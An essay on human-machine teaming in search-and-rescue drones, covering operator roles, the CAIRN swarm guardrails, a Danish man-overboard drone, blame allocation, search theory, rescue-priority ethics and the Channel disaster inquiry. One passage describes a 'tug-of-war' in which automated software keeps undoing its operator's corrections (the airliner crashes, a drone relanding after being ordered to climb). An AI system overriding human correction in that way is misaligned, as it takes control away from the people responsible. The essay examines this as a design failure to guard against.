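A governor that can only block an officer's orders gives her limited help. It cannot show her where its assessment is uncertain or take in what she knows about the boat in front of her. Supporters of human-machine teaming want people and software to exchange this kind of information during a task and make the important decisions together. Most of the systems described below are drones that search for missing people, but some projects develop similar methods for armed forces.

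### Controller, supervisor and partner

Suppose a drone reports a pale shape in the water that may be a person. What happens next depends on the operator's role.

| Operator's role | What the drone does | What the operator does | If she does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Sends the picture and waits for an order | Decides whether it should go closer, drop a flotation device or move on | Nothing more happens |
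| Supervisor | Goes closer and prepares to drop the device by itself | Watches, and cancels the drop if something looks wrong | The drop goes ahead |
| Partner | Sends the picture, explains its doubts and proposes a next step | Adds what she knows and settles the next step with the machine | The drone follows a default that people chose before the flight |

A partner and the machine exchange more information before either acts than the machine does with a controller, who is in the loop, or a supervisor, who is on the loop. For example, a drone may detect a shape in the water. The operator may know that a trawler lost a white fender nearby an hour ago, while the drone's thermal camera shows that the shape is warmer than the water. A partner would see both facts before deciding, whereas a controller would have to think of requesting the thermal picture, and a supervisor who remembered the fender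 might cancel the approach.

Haagensen argues that technology takes over repetitive work and so leaves shore staff, who act as supervisors, more capacity for judgement and problem solving. This is probably true on a quiet night, but when several vessels need attention at once, a supervisor first has to find out what each one has been doing.

Researchers disagree about how much a machine must do by itself to count as a partner. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey of the field by Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), rates the machine's autonomy in such a team as low to medium, while some engineers expect the machine to be able to do the whole task. Calling a drone a partner therefore reveals little about what it does alone. Chen and colleagues put more weight on a "shared mental model", the team's common understanding of the task's goals and procedures, and of who does what and what each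 can expect from the other.

### Adding a person to the control loop

Engineers often build self-directing machines around a control loop called MAPE-K. The machine monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses the data to decide whether anything needs to change, plans the change and executes it. The K stands for the knowledge that all four steps share, such as a map and the mission's goals. The loop is for machines that run by themselves, so it does not specify where a person contributes.

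*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) adds a person to every step of the MAPE-K loop. The machine monitors the operator as well as its surroundings, recording her instructions, workload and response time. During analysis it gives her a live view, because a still picture is out of date within seconds. She can change the plan or take over a task, and she and the machine each carry out parts of the plan.

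They organise the loop around eight "teaming factors", which they adapt from earlier research and place in three groups:

- **Transparency** means that each side can see what the other is doing (observability) and what it is about to do (predictability).
- **Augmented cognition** covers alerts about critical problems (directing attention), ways to compare possible plans (solution exploration) and the ability to change course when something unexpected happens (adaptability).
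- **Coordination** requires that the operator can redirect the machine (directability), that she knows how far to rely on it in the present conditions (calibrated trust), and that both work from the same assumptions (common ground).

The main example for this view is a drone that has found someone in the water and can deliver a flotation device. If a rescue boat is about to reach the person, dropping the device could get in the boat's way and create a danger. A drone with a controller would wait for instructions. A drone with a supervisor might start the delivery and rely on her to cancel it in time. In a team, the drone and the operator would compare what each can do and decide together whether the drop would help.

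Suppose the boat is 90 seconds away and the drone's camera shows the swimmer's head going under. The coxswain knows when he will arrive but can't see the swimmer over the waves. Either fact alone could lead to the wrong choice. If the drone had the boat's position, a simple rule would often be enough to decide. But the coxswain may also know that his engine is failing, and no designer can list every such fact in advance.

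The drone also needs a way to detect when it should alert the operator. Its vision software calculates two scores for each sighting. The confidence score is the probability that it has classified the object correctly. The reliability score reflects image noise and how far the conditions differ from those in its training pictures. A 90% confidence score for a person means little in fog if the software was trained only on pictures taken in sunshine. When reliability is low, the drone sends an alert, and the operator confirms or rejects the sighting. If she doesn't respond within a set time, the system records that and, in the wording of the algorithm, "Responsibility reverts to UAV", meaning the drone.

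A person and a machine can also undo each other's actions. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war, and cite the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Software on those airliners wrongly calculated that the nose was too high and kept pushing it down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. In a milder case, glare from a river confuses a drone's sensors and it starts to land on the water. The operator orders it to climb, but the drone starts to land again as soon as its software resumes control. The simplest remedy Cleland-Huang and colleagues propose is to detect the repeated pattern and limit the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it.

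Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe how to build a human-machine team, using examples from their own drone system. They do not measure whether such a team finds more people than a supervisor would, and they caution that partnerships may need to be different where the danger is greater.

### When a drone swarm acts and when it asks

An operator with seven drones cannot take part in every decision about a floating object. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets rules for which decisions need her. The paper's system, CAIRN, searches for people lost on land. It compares five search strategies, which focus on trails, shelters, waterways, the contours of the land or the area around the person's last known position. It gives each a probability based on the terrain, the weather and a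 description of the missing person. Small children, for example, usually stay close to where they were last seen.

When a drone finds an object, a language model assesses whether the object is relevant and where to search next. Such models can give inconsistent answers to the same question. In one example, the missing cyclist had a red bicycle and the picture showed a blue and black one. When the researchers entered the same question twice, the model classified the bicycle as a relevant clue one time and as irrelevant the other.

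The main guardrail depends on whether CAIRN assigns one strategy a much higher probability than the others. If the regional search has a probability of 65% and the others have 12% or less, a drone may switch to the regional search or act alone within it, but needs approval to leave it. If four strategies have between 21% and 23% and the fifth has 12%, a drone may switch among the four as long as it notifies the operator, and needs approval only to switch to the fifth.

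Suppose the regional search has a probability of 65% and the waterways search 12% when a drone finds a red hat, like the missing girl's, floating in a lake. CAIRN multiplies the probability of the waterways search by 1 plus the strength of the clue, then rescales all five probabilities to add up to 100%. In the published example, relevance makes up half of the clue's strength, while confidence in recognising the object and confidence in what it implies make up a quarter each. All three are high for the hat, and CAIRN scores "high" as 0.8, so the clue's strength is also 0.8. The waterways search rises to about 20% and the regional search falls to about 59%. The waterways search would need three clues this strong to overtake the regional search, so until then a drone needs the operator's approval to switch to it.

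This is a good moment to involve her, because the clue contradicts the system's earlier estimate. The rule helps less if the initial estimate is wrong and the drones find nothing that contradicts it, because they can then keep searching the wrong area without needing her approval.

CAIRN has four other guardrails. It weighs the drawbacks of an action against its likely value, so a drone may make a two-minute detour without operator approval to inspect a red object in a tree. Language models in the roles of safety, ethics and regulatory advisers check each plan. If their assessments cannot be reconciled, for instance on whether to enter protected airspace to look for a capsized boat, the operator decides. Fixed limits on altitude, range and battery reserve apply regardless of the models' output. The operator can also inspect the reasons for a decision and intervene at any time.

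Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN only in simulation, with seven profiles of missing people, 20 clues and three locations. In the search for the girl, the system dismissed a pair of spectacles and treated a doll as relevant. After a drone spotted the hat, the operator approved the move to the lake, and a drone found the girl on the shore. The system behaved as its designers expected, but they report no success rate and no comparison with an ordinary grid search. They had also set many of the probabilities by hand and placed the relevant clues along routes a lost person might take. The simulation therefore shows that the parts work together, but not that the swarm would find people in a real search.

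The system was also slow. Each stage that used the language model GPT-4o took 30 to 45 seconds, so five reasoning stages in a row would take two and a half to nearly four minutes, not counting any wait for the operator. The delay matters little for a hat in a lake, but a swimmer may disappear behind the waves in that time. A newer model might be faster.

Another problem is that a language model checking a language model may share its mistakes. A follow-up paper, *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025), adds a check that is independent of the language model. This check uses the time elapsed, walking speeds over the terrain, and people's tendency to head for features such as trails and shorelines to calculate where the missing person could be. If the language model proposes searching an area that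 is implausible or would take too many resources, the proposal goes to a person. At sea, a drift forecast would have to replace the walking speeds.

### The Danish man-overboard drone

Such a forecast guides a drone under development at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), which searches for people who have fallen from ships. The drone and the ship's crew divide the work according to what each can do. Under the plan described in New Atlas' *Life-saving autonomous drone could find people who fall off ships*, the drone takes off from the moving ship once someone has confirmed the accident. It searches for the person, drops an inflatable life jacket with a GPS transmitter, and guides the rescue boat. Meanwhile the crew stop the ship, lower the boat, and then lift the person out of the water. The drone cannot lift people out, and the Corsair off Oman likewise needed a helicopter to finish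 its rescue.

The drone's height helps because a crew in a low boat can easily miss a head among waves. The flotation device could also give the crew more time to reach the person. DTU's *Turning the tide* (2025) states that a person can live for up to 30 minutes in water below 10°C, or up to two hours with an inflatable device.

The software predicts where the person has gone by combining the ship's measurements of wind and current with a standard model of drift. A person in the water moves with the current, and the wind also pushes them downwind at about 1.9% of its speed. At 10 metres per second, the wind alone moves them about 230 metres in 20 minutes. The search area grows over time because the measurements are uncertain, and the software updates it every second.

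DTU's *Drones to the rescue* (2026) reports that, according to test results so far, the drone would locate more than 80% of people in distress. *Dynamic UAV-based search operations using probabilistic diffusion modeling* (Angelis and Boukas, 2026) gives the same figure for simulated searches in which the drone started 20 minutes after the accident and its detector succeeded only 30% of the time. A weak detector can still give a good result if the drone looks repeatedly. If each look had an independent 30% chance of success, five looks would find the person 83% of the time. Real looks are not independent, however, because dark clothing or low sun may cause the camera to miss the person on every pass.

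Physical tests have been more modest. The team has flown the drone over land and over the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, where it searched for a mannequin in a heated vest. The abstract of *UAV Design for Fully Autonomous Man Overboard Detection* (2024) claims that preliminary flights indicated the drone met "all the necessary requirements" for autonomous rescue at sea. That seems premature, since DTU was still testing the drone's search accuracy in 2026.

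The prototype weighs 24.8 kilograms and can fly for 30 minutes. It can search at most one square kilometre, depending on the weather and its load. Landing on a swaying ship can take up to five minutes, a sixth of the flight time, though the team is working on a method that takes about three seconds. DTU expects heavy regulation of shipping to require extensive testing, so coastguards may use the drone before passenger ships do.

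So far this is more a division of labour than a partnership. The project aims for a drone that completes its part without human intervention, and DTU does not describe how the boat's crew could delay the drop as they approach. People might also want to share the decision about whether a drone with a low battery should return to the ship or keep searching until it falls into the sea. A captain might be willing to lose a drone for another five minutes of searching, but can make that choice only if the designers have built it into the software.

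### Blame, credit and too many drones

The main objections to partnership are moral and practical. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews them as they apply to drone swarms in crisis management, without reporting a new experiment. The review comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch research project that develops such swarms for both armed forces and first responders.

A human partner shares the blame when a joint decision goes wrong, but nobody can meaningfully blame a drone. Longo describes how everyone else can pass the blame along: the designers can say they built only an early framework, the managers that they relied on experts, and the operator that the system acted by itself. In practice, it tends to fall on the operator because she was nearest. Longo calls this the "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish that refers to the part of a car that absorbs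 the force of a crash.

The rule that responsibility reverts to the drone when the operator does not respond illustrates the problem. In engineering terms, the rule means that the drone chooses the next step. But moral responsibility cannot pass to the drone, so it stays with people, including whoever set the waiting period and whoever assigned one operator so many drones.

Supporters can reply that people can work in partnership with something that cannot be held responsible. A handler and a search dog work as a team, for example, but nobody blames the dog for missing a scent. The comparison is imperfect because a handler usually works with one dog for years, while an operator may get a new version of the software every month. Longo proposes assigning responsibility by role. Engineers would be responsible for whether the screen shows uncertainty accurately, the operator for when she intervenes,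 the commander for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. This helps only if each of them has the authority and information to do their part.

Calling the machine a "partner" can also hide who made a decision. Suppose a drone examines casualties and a screen shows the operator a priority category for each. Longo cites an experiment in which heart-rate measurements from a drone failed in a third of recordings. If the software reduces such readings to a single score, the operator approves a category without seeing how doubtful it is. The log then records her approval, and an investigator may conclude that she and the system decided together, although the software made nearly all of the judgement.

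One reply is that decisions were already fragmented before machines were involved. Research on military targeting, which Longo also cites, found that no single person fully controls the process from finding a target to assessing the strike. This fairly answers the claim that autonomy created the problem, but it does not make the problem harmless. A better remedy is a log that records what the operator could see, what the software recommended, and whether she changed anything.

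The practical objection is that a swarm produces more reports than one person can examine. Suppose each of 12 drones reports a possible swimmer every four minutes and the operator needs 25 seconds to examine each report. She receives 180 reports an hour and can examine 144. The 36 left over would take her another 15 minutes, and one of them may show a person in cold water. She could keep up by spending less time on each report, but she would then be more likely to approve whatever the software suggests.

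Better software can reduce the number of requests. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) found, in simulation and in user studies with real robots, that a policy which had learnt when to request help improved exploration while sending fewer alerts and lowering the operator's workload. This is encouraging evidence against the overload objection, but exploring an area well is different from recognising a swimmer, and a system that sends fewer alerts may also suppress an important one. More human involvement does not always help. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites a comparison of human-robot teams with fully autonomous ones in search and rescue, in which operators helped when they redirected robots to cover ground better or get through difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

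Another method is to measure the operator's brain activity, heart rate or eye movements and shift work to the swarm when she seems overloaded. Longo warns that the operator may not understand why the work has shifted, and that her employer may later use the data to judge her performance. If the software takes over whenever a case becomes difficult, she also loses practice at making the decisions she remains responsible for.

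Longo's main reply to the overload objection is that a person does not need to direct every drone. The swarm can search, map and detect hazards by itself, while people keep authority over rescue priorities, the risks to rescuers and exceptional cases. This is convincing, but it makes the operator a partner in only some decisions and a supervisor for the rest. People should know before the mission starts which decisions they share with the machine and which they only supervise.

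### What a partnership must provide

For the decisions they share, the operator needs the machine's reasons and its uncertainty. A label such as "Person, 70%" is not enough. If the screen shows "Warm object, right size, seen once, glare on the camera", she knows what to check and can more easily notice when the software has relied on something irrelevant. The screen should also mark areas the drones could not see properly, so that she does not mistake them for empty water.

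She must also have the right to refuse the machine's proposal, and her refusal has to last. If the software repeats the action a few seconds later, as it did on the two airliners, she has no real control. In an attack, her refusal should prevent the weapon from firing until she gives a new order. In a search, the shape she dismisses may be a swimmer, so the drone should keep the position and the picture so that someone can look again. Her superiors must accept reasonable refusals, since an operator who expects punishment for slowing the mission will probably approve everything.

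An operator's right to refuse is worth little if she has no time to use it. If the drone waits only five seconds for an answer, she can do little more than guess, but if it waits five minutes, the person in the water may drift away or drown. Designers can ease this conflict by letting the drone take useful, reversible actions, such as circling and taking more pictures, while she considers those that can't be reversed. Against an incoming missile, there may be no time for any exchange. A navy that lets its software fire in that case should describe the operator as a supervisor, or as someone who set the limits in advance, and not claim that she shared the decision.

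Finally, the team needs a default for when the link fails. Longo lists this among the questions that developers should answer, and existing designs differ in what the drone does when an operator doesn't respond. In the 2022 control loop, the drone decides after the waiting period. The drones that Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe continue their current task while they wait for an answer. That is sensible when the request concerns a backpack on a trail, but a drone that continued its search pattern after spotting a possible swimmer would fly away from them.

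The default should depend on which mistake would be worse. A rescue drone that loses contact should usually drop its life jacket, because a swimmer may drown without it, and if the drone has mistaken a buoy for a swimmer, only a life jacket is wasted. A weapon that needs approval to fire should hold its fire if it loses contact. With the approaching boat, the crew could agree beforehand that the drone will drop the device unless the boat was less than two minutes away at last contact or is visible to the camera. The operator and the boat's crew also need to know this default so that they can plan around the drone when they can no longer reach it.

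## Whose rescue comes first

A default can determine what a drone does about one swimmer when the operator doesn't answer. If people are in danger in two places and only one drone is near, someone also has to decide who waits. Planners can use search theory to predict how many people the drone is likely to find in each place, but not to decide whether finding the most people is the right aim. A small change in that aim can send the drone to the other place.

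### Coverage and detection

Planners multiply the probability of containment by the probability of detection, and they work out the second from *coverage*, which is the area swept divided by the area to search. A drone that can spot a swimmer anywhere in a strip half a kilometre wide, and that flies at 60 kilometres an hour, sweeps 30 square kilometres in an hour. If the search area is 60 square kilometres, its coverage is 0.5. A standard formula then gives the probability of detection:

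probability of detection = 1 − e^(−coverage)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The mathematician Bernard Koopman developed the formula while working on submarine hunting for the US Navy in the Second World War. It assumes that the searchers' tracks are roughly random, so some overlap and others leave gaps. A coverage of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of detection, 1 gives 63% and 2 gives 86%, so each further hour spent searching the same water adds less than the one before.

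The width of the strip depends on what the searchers are looking for. During the Channel disaster of November 2021, helicopter R163 flew tracks 0.7 nautical miles apart. According to the Cranston Inquiry (2026), the international search manual recommends this spacing for boats of 6 to 10 metres in the conditions of that night, but closer tracks for a person in the water. With evenly spaced tracks, coverage is the width of the strip divided by the distance between tracks. Suppose the crew could spot a boat in a strip 0.7 nautical miles wide, but a person in the water in a strip 0.1 nautical miles wide. The flight would then have a 63% chance of detecting a boat in the area and a 13% chance of detecting a person in the water.

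HM Coastguard had not done formal search planning for the flight. The inquiry found that the Coastguard therefore could not know whether the search had worked, or safely rely on its result when deciding to stop. Rescuers could make the same mistake with a map that colours every square a drone has flown over, unless the map also shows the probability that a swimmer there was missed.

Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue*, designed a planner around these quantities, with migrants in the Mediterranean in mind. Their drone carries a thermal camera that points straight down. Flying higher brings more water into view, so a missing person is more likely to be in the picture, but that person fills fewer pixels and is easier to miss. The planner multiplies the probability that the person is in the picture by the probability of detecting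 them if they are, and picks the altitude with the highest product. To set the search area, they assumed that the position a witness reported could be wrong by 800 metres and simulated 20 minutes of drift, which gave a square 1.2 kilometres on each side.

They also had to tell the planner what a good flight is, and they chose to minimise the average time that people wait. If the drone saves one of two swimmers after 10 minutes and the other after 30, the flight scores 20 minutes. They rejected two obvious alternatives. If the aim were to cover as much water as possible, the drone would fly high and fast and miss people. If the aim were to save as many people as possible by the end of the mission, a rescue after five minutes would count the same as one after an hour.

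This is a sensible aim for one group of people in similar danger, but less suitable for comparing groups. A minute's wait counts the same for someone on a dry raft as for someone in cold water. A death also makes little difference to the score on a short flight. If the mission lasts 30 minutes, a person who drowns adds 30 minutes to the score, the same as a person whom the drone saves at the end.

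Marques and colleagues presented a method that they had not yet tested in a full search. The newer software for the Danish man-overboard drone uses the same kind of calculation, but it searches for one person at a time, so it doesn't need to rank people.

### One drone and two sites

Suppose a drone can sweep 30 square kilometres in its single hour of flight. Six people are in cold water at site A, and 20 are on a raft at site B. Each group has a 90% chance of being inside the search area at its site.

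| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6, in cold water | 20, on a raft |
| Area to search | 60 km² | 30 km² |
| Coverage in one hour | 0.5 | 1 |
| Probability of detection | 39% | 63% |
| Chance of success, with 90% containment | 35% | 57% |
| People found, on average | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Chance of survival if found now | 90% | 98% |
| Chance of survival if left until later | 20% | 90% |
| Extra survivors, on average | 1.5 | 0.9 |

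Finding someone at A now raises that person's chance of survival by 70 percentage points, so finding 2.1 people there adds about 1.5 survivors. At B the gain is only 8 points, because most people on the raft would live anyway, so finding 11.4 people adds about 0.9. A planner that maximises the number of people found sends the drone to B, while one that maximises the number of survivors sends it to A. Either aim could truthfully be described as "rescuing as many people as possible".

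The order also depends on the chance that people on the raft survive until later, which nobody at sea knows very well. If that chance is below about 85% instead of 90%, B comes first on both aims. A slow leak or a rising wind could lower it that much. The operator therefore needs to see how close the ranking is and which assumption would reverse it, not just "Site A: priority 1".

Each further sweep of a site adds less, so it may be better for the drone to split its hour between sites. With these figures, it would do slightly better to leave A after about 51 minutes and spend the rest at B, but a single minute of flying between them would cancel the gain.

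Rescue services estimate survival from factors such as water temperature, clothing and lifejackets. The Cranston Inquiry recommended that HM Coastguard examine whether it uses the best model for cold water. The Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026), the government's interim response, says it does, because the model follows the international guidance. That is a weak reason, since the same response describes a US Coast Guard-led project to find out whether the guidance needs updating. HM Coastguard has been supplying that project with data on people who fell into British waters since 2022.

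Planners also weigh the people they know about against people who have not called yet. On the night of the Channel disaster, HM Coastguard and Border Force were reluctant to send more than one vessel, because they already had too few and expected a busy day to follow. The inquiry called this concern about the next day understandable, but found that the coastguard should have considered sending another vessel when it learned that four boats were in the same area, with more people on board than the one ship could carry. Keeping a boat in port for the next day puts tomorrow's callers ahead of tonight's, and software that optimises a week of rescues could do this routinely without anyone noticing.

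### Most lives, greatest need, equal chances or first call

People who agree on all the figures may still disagree about where the drone should go. The most familiar principle is to save the most lives, which means sending the drone to A. This principle is appealing because it counts every life equally, regardless of nationality, job or age. Its main disadvantage is that it can keep neglecting the same people, because those who are far from shore or scattered over a wide area take longer to find, and an hour spent on them usually saves fewer lives.

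Another principle is to go first to whoever is in greatest danger. This also favours A, because the people there have a 20% chance of survival without immediate help, while those on the raft have a 90% chance. The two principles conflict when help would do little for the person in greatest danger. Suppose a single swimmer in near-freezing water has a 2% chance of survival if left and a 6% chance if the drone finds him. He is in greater danger than anyone at A or B, but sending the drone to him instead of to A would lose about 1.5 expected survivors and gain at most 0.04. Few people would accept a rule that required this, so rescuers who speak of urgency usually mean urgency among those they can still help.

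The philosopher John Taurek argued that rescuers should not choose whom to save by counting lives. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. He reasoned that each of the five stands to lose one life, just as the sixth person does, and that no one experiences the five losses combined.

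Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that giving each person equal weight means saving the larger group, since more people then carry more weight. T. M. Scanlon later defended the same conclusion without adding up losses. Suppose there is one swimmer to the east and one to the west, and the drone can reach only one of them. A coin toss seems fair. If a second swimmer then appears in the east and the operator still tosses the coin, his presence has made no difference to what she does, although his life is at stake too, and he can fairly complain. Michael Otsuka objected that this argument still adds up losses, because the second swimmer tips the balance only in combination with the first.

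Scanlon's argument is persuasive when everyone has the same amount to lose. For those who still find the argument harsh on the smaller group, a weighted lottery is a compromise. Each of the 26 people at the two sites would get one ticket, and the drone would go to the winner's site. The people at A would have a 23% chance of getting the drone first, and those at B 77%.

Neither lottery fits the worked example well. Taurek's six people all die without the drug, whereas those on the raft probably survive without the drone, so their claim to its first hour is weaker than that of the people in the water. Tossing a coin would also save about 0.3 fewer people on average than going to A. A random choice is more useful when the calculation cannot separate two groups, for instance if people on the raft have around an 85% chance of surviving until a later rescue. Choosing at random then makes almost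 no difference to the expected number of survivors, and it prevents a small quirk in the software from putting the same kind of boat second every time.

The fourth principle sends the drone to whichever site raised the alarm first, regardless of anything in the table. An officer can apply it without estimating anyone's chance of survival, callers gain nothing by exaggerating, and anyone can check afterwards whether the service followed it. But the first caller is often the one with a charged phone and a good signal, while people already in the water may be unable to call. The order of calls is therefore a poor way to rank sites. It is more useful for limiting changes of course, because a drone that turned towards every new and slightly more urgent call might spend its hour in transit and reach nobody.

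### Triage before anyone is out of the water

Rescuers already combine these principles when they sort casualties. In *Development of a novel 'In-Water Mass Casualty Triage Tool'*, Barton, Morgan and Tipton (2025) point out that existing triage systems require rescuers to take people out of the water before sorting them. By then the crew have already made the most important choice, whom to pull out first. Barton and colleagues propose ranking people while they are still in the water by how likely they are to survive immersion.

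HM Coastguard has developed its own tool for this, which appears in the Cranston Inquiry's *Multiple Casualty In-Water Triage Tool* as a one-page flowchart with three levels of priority. Its questions include whether a person is swimming or floating purposefully, has an effective flotation device, has their airway below the surface, or shows signs of movement. HM Coastguard's *Multiple Persons in the Water MPIW triage process discussion* (2024), notes of a meeting with French colleagues, describes the order in which crews work. They scan the area and first assess people who are floating or not swimming but whose airway is above the surface. They rescue people with their airway under water and no purposeful movement only if resources allow.

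The last group is in the most immediate danger, so a rule based only on urgency would put it first. The crew put it last, presumably because several people who are still breathing may die in the time it takes to recover one who is unresponsive. This is close to the principle of saving the most lives, and it relies on questions that a cold and frightened crew can answer in seconds.

A drone's camera could also answer some of these questions. From overhead, it may show whose mouth is above the surface better than a crew at water level can see, and the drone could mark those people on the coxswain's screen. It would be less reliable at telling whether someone is swimming or being moved by the waves. A person should also decide when triage begins. In HM Coastguard's procedure, it begins when the coxswain or helm judges that the situation is beyond what the rescuers on the scene can handle and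 declares this to the coastguard. No fixed number of casualties triggers it. One reason for the declaration is that it gives the crew some protection, since nobody should later judge them as if they could have given everyone routine care.

The inquiry recommended that British rescuers formally adopt the procedure. According to the Department for Transport, the lifeboat charity RNLI has since given the tool to all its crews, and in March 2026 HM Coastguard shared it with its other partners, including the company that flies its helicopters. Rescuers tested it in two live exercises and planned a third for October 2026. These tests can show whether crews are able to follow the tool, but it is much harder to find out whether it saves more people than an experienced coxswain's own judgement.

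### What the law rules out

The law does not require any one of these principles, but it excludes some reasons for putting one person before another. The duty to help people under the Search and Rescue Convention applies regardless of their nationality, their status or the circumstances in which rescuers find them. Galani (2025), in *Human Rights Obligations in Maritime Search and Rescue*, explains that the duty covers people who were breaking the law, such as smugglers, or who set out on a reckless voyage. It would therefore be unlawful to design a planner that ranks a yacht above a migrant boat because the yacht's crew are citizens, or because the migrants chose to take the risk.

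Galani also describes the duty as one of means and not of result, so states must take reasonable measures but do not have to save everyone. In a case about a migrant boat that sank near the Greek island of Farmakonisi, killing 11 people, the European Court of Human Rights held that judges should assess the authorities' operational choices in light of how many people were crossing the Aegean. A coordinator who sends her only drone to A has therefore not broken the law merely because someone dies at B, though she would be in a weaker legal position if she could not explain why she chose A.

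The convention itself roughly ranks cases by urgency. Under IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention on maritime search and rescue* (1998), a rescue centre must evaluate each report and place it in one of three phases. In the uncertainty phase, someone is missing or overdue. In the alert phase, attempts to make contact have failed, or a vessel has a fault that is unlikely to put it in distress. The distress phase requires reasonable certainty of grave and imminent danger. Software could help sort reports this way, but the phases cannot rank A and B, because people at both sites are in distress.

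In war, Article 12 of the Second Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first among the wounded, sick and shipwrecked in a warring party's power. A ship's doctor may not treat an officer before a sailor, or a countryman before a prisoner, if the sailor or prisoner needs care more urgently. A drone that examines casualties on deck may therefore use bleeding, breathing and body temperature to prioritise them, but not uniform, rank or language.

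### May a navy look for its own people first?

Article 12's rule on priority covers treatment, and a sailor still drifting in open water may not be in anyone's power yet. Article 18 requires warring parties to search for the shipwrecked but does not set an order. A commander could therefore argue that he may search for his own crew first, provided he looks for the enemy's sailors afterwards. But the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law concludes that parties must search for and collect the wounded, sick and shipwrecked "without adverse distinction", which covers the search as well as the treatment.

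The moral argument for the commander is that a navy owes its own sailors something extra. It sent them into danger, and they may have gone because they trusted it to come for them. Parents are allowed to save their own child before a stranger's, and many people would think less of a navy that gave its own crew no priority over the enemy's.

But a navy is a public service with a legal duty to both groups. In this it is more like a lifeguard than a parent, and a lifeguard may not leave a stranger to drown while he fetches a friend who is in less danger. An "own side first" rule would also affect the two sides very unevenly. The fleet that wins a battle usually controls the water afterwards, and most of the people in the water come from the fleet that lost. Those sailors would nearly always be rescued last, and more of them would die because of the delay.

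A navy may still reach its own people sooner for reasons unrelated to their side. Suppose its pilot has a radio beacon that narrows the search to 2 square kilometres, while ten enemy sailors are somewhere within 60 square kilometres. The drone from the worked example can search the pilot's area to a coverage of 2 in about eight minutes, which gives an 86% chance of detecting him if he is there. Searching for him first delays the search for the sailors by those eight minutes, and a planner without nationality data might well choose the same order. If the sailors were in the water and the pilot was in a dry raft, the same planner would usually leave him until later, and the navy should accept that order too.

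Writing a preference for rescuing one's own side into software makes it harder to defend. A captain who looks for his own men first can say that he judged them to be in greater danger, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. If planning software gives each friendly life double weight, any investigator can find that in the code. The safest design leaves nationality out of the ranking and lets an officer depart from that ranking only by giving a reason.

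### Faces, silence and disbelief

Even a planner that never uses nationality can put the same people last, because its estimates depend on data that are better for some people than for others.

The detector is one source of bias. Marques and colleagues chose their drone's altitude for a target half a metre across, based partly on the average width of human shoulders. A child half that width would span the same number of pixels only if the drone flew at half the height. A detector trained on pictures of volunteers in bright lifejackets may also be worse at finding people in dark clothes. Thermal cameras reduce that problem, but someone who has been in cold water for hours probably stands out less from the water, so the people in most danger may be the hardest to see.

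This affects the ranking as well as the search. If the drone's camera can detect the people at site A only in a strip half as wide, coverage there falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the expected extra survivors fall from 1.5 to about 0.8. Site B, at 0.9, then ranks first. That ranking is correct for this drone, because it would save fewer people at A with that camera. The unfairness comes from whoever chose the camera and the training pictures, and the remedy is to improve the camera and pictures or send a different aircraft.

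Missing signals are another source. Merchant ships carry equipment that reports their identity and position. The Department for Transport notes that migrant boats in the Channel are unregistered, have no distinctive markings and carry no device that gives an accurate position. In 2021 HM Coastguard relied on phone calls and on WhatsApp messages sent to a mobile phone that was not connected to its main systems. The Cranston Inquiry found that on the night of the disaster staff at first missed a location that people on the boat had sent to this phone, and did not answer some of their calls. Since February 2022, a web-based system has given the coastguard translated messages, positions and video from people on board who have phones. The coastguard also uses drones to match callers to boats, which helps even when a phone has died.

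A planner that learns from past incidents has a related problem, because it can learn only from recorded ones. Marques and colleagues counted over 26,000 recorded disappearances in the Mediterranean between 2014 and 2023, and noted that the real number is much higher because unseen accidents go unreported. If software sent patrols to where earlier patrols had found people, it would keep neglecting the routes where boats sink unseen. Longo warns of a similar effect, in which being visible to the system gradually comes to mean being eligible for rescue. Marques and colleagues want to use drones to patrol migrant routes before anyone calls, which would supply some of the missing data.

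Silence is particularly easy to misread because calls from a boat stop both when its passengers have been rescued and when they are in the water with wet phones. Under the Search and Rescue Convention, failed attempts at contact can move a case up from uncertainty to alert and then to distress. The coordinator in the Channel instead treated silence as a sign of less danger. When the calls stopped and the searchers found no sinking boat, he did not seriously consider that everyone might have gone into the water.

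#### The calls that HM Coastguard did not believe

The Cranston Inquiry traced this reasoning to a widespread belief in HM Coastguard that people calling from small boats regularly exaggerated their distress. At first, the coordinator at Dover thought that night's case might be a real emergency. He took the first call from the boat at 01:48, and at 02:27 he broadcast a Mayday relay, a request for help to all vessels in the area. But his team treated later calls as less urgent.

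The search then depended on what the searchers had been told. HM Coastguard asked R163's crew to look for several small boats but did not tell them that one was sinking or that people might be in the water. The captain told the inquiry that such information "does change things". Border Force's cutter *Valiant* took people off three boats, none of which matched what HM Coastguard knew about the sinking one. The coordinator nevertheless concluded that the second was the boat that had called, while the written record named the first instead. Nobody noticed that these two identifications, both of them wrong, contradicted each other.

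Michael Tipton, a co-author of the in-water triage proposal and the inquiry's expert on survival, concluded that most of the people were probably still alive when *Valiant* reached the Mayday position at about 03:24, and that a few may have lived until the early afternoon. HM Coastguard did nothing to search for them between 06:46, when *Valiant* stopped searching, and 12:57, when it heard that a fishing vessel had found bodies. The inquiry established that at least 33 people had been on board, of whom two survived.

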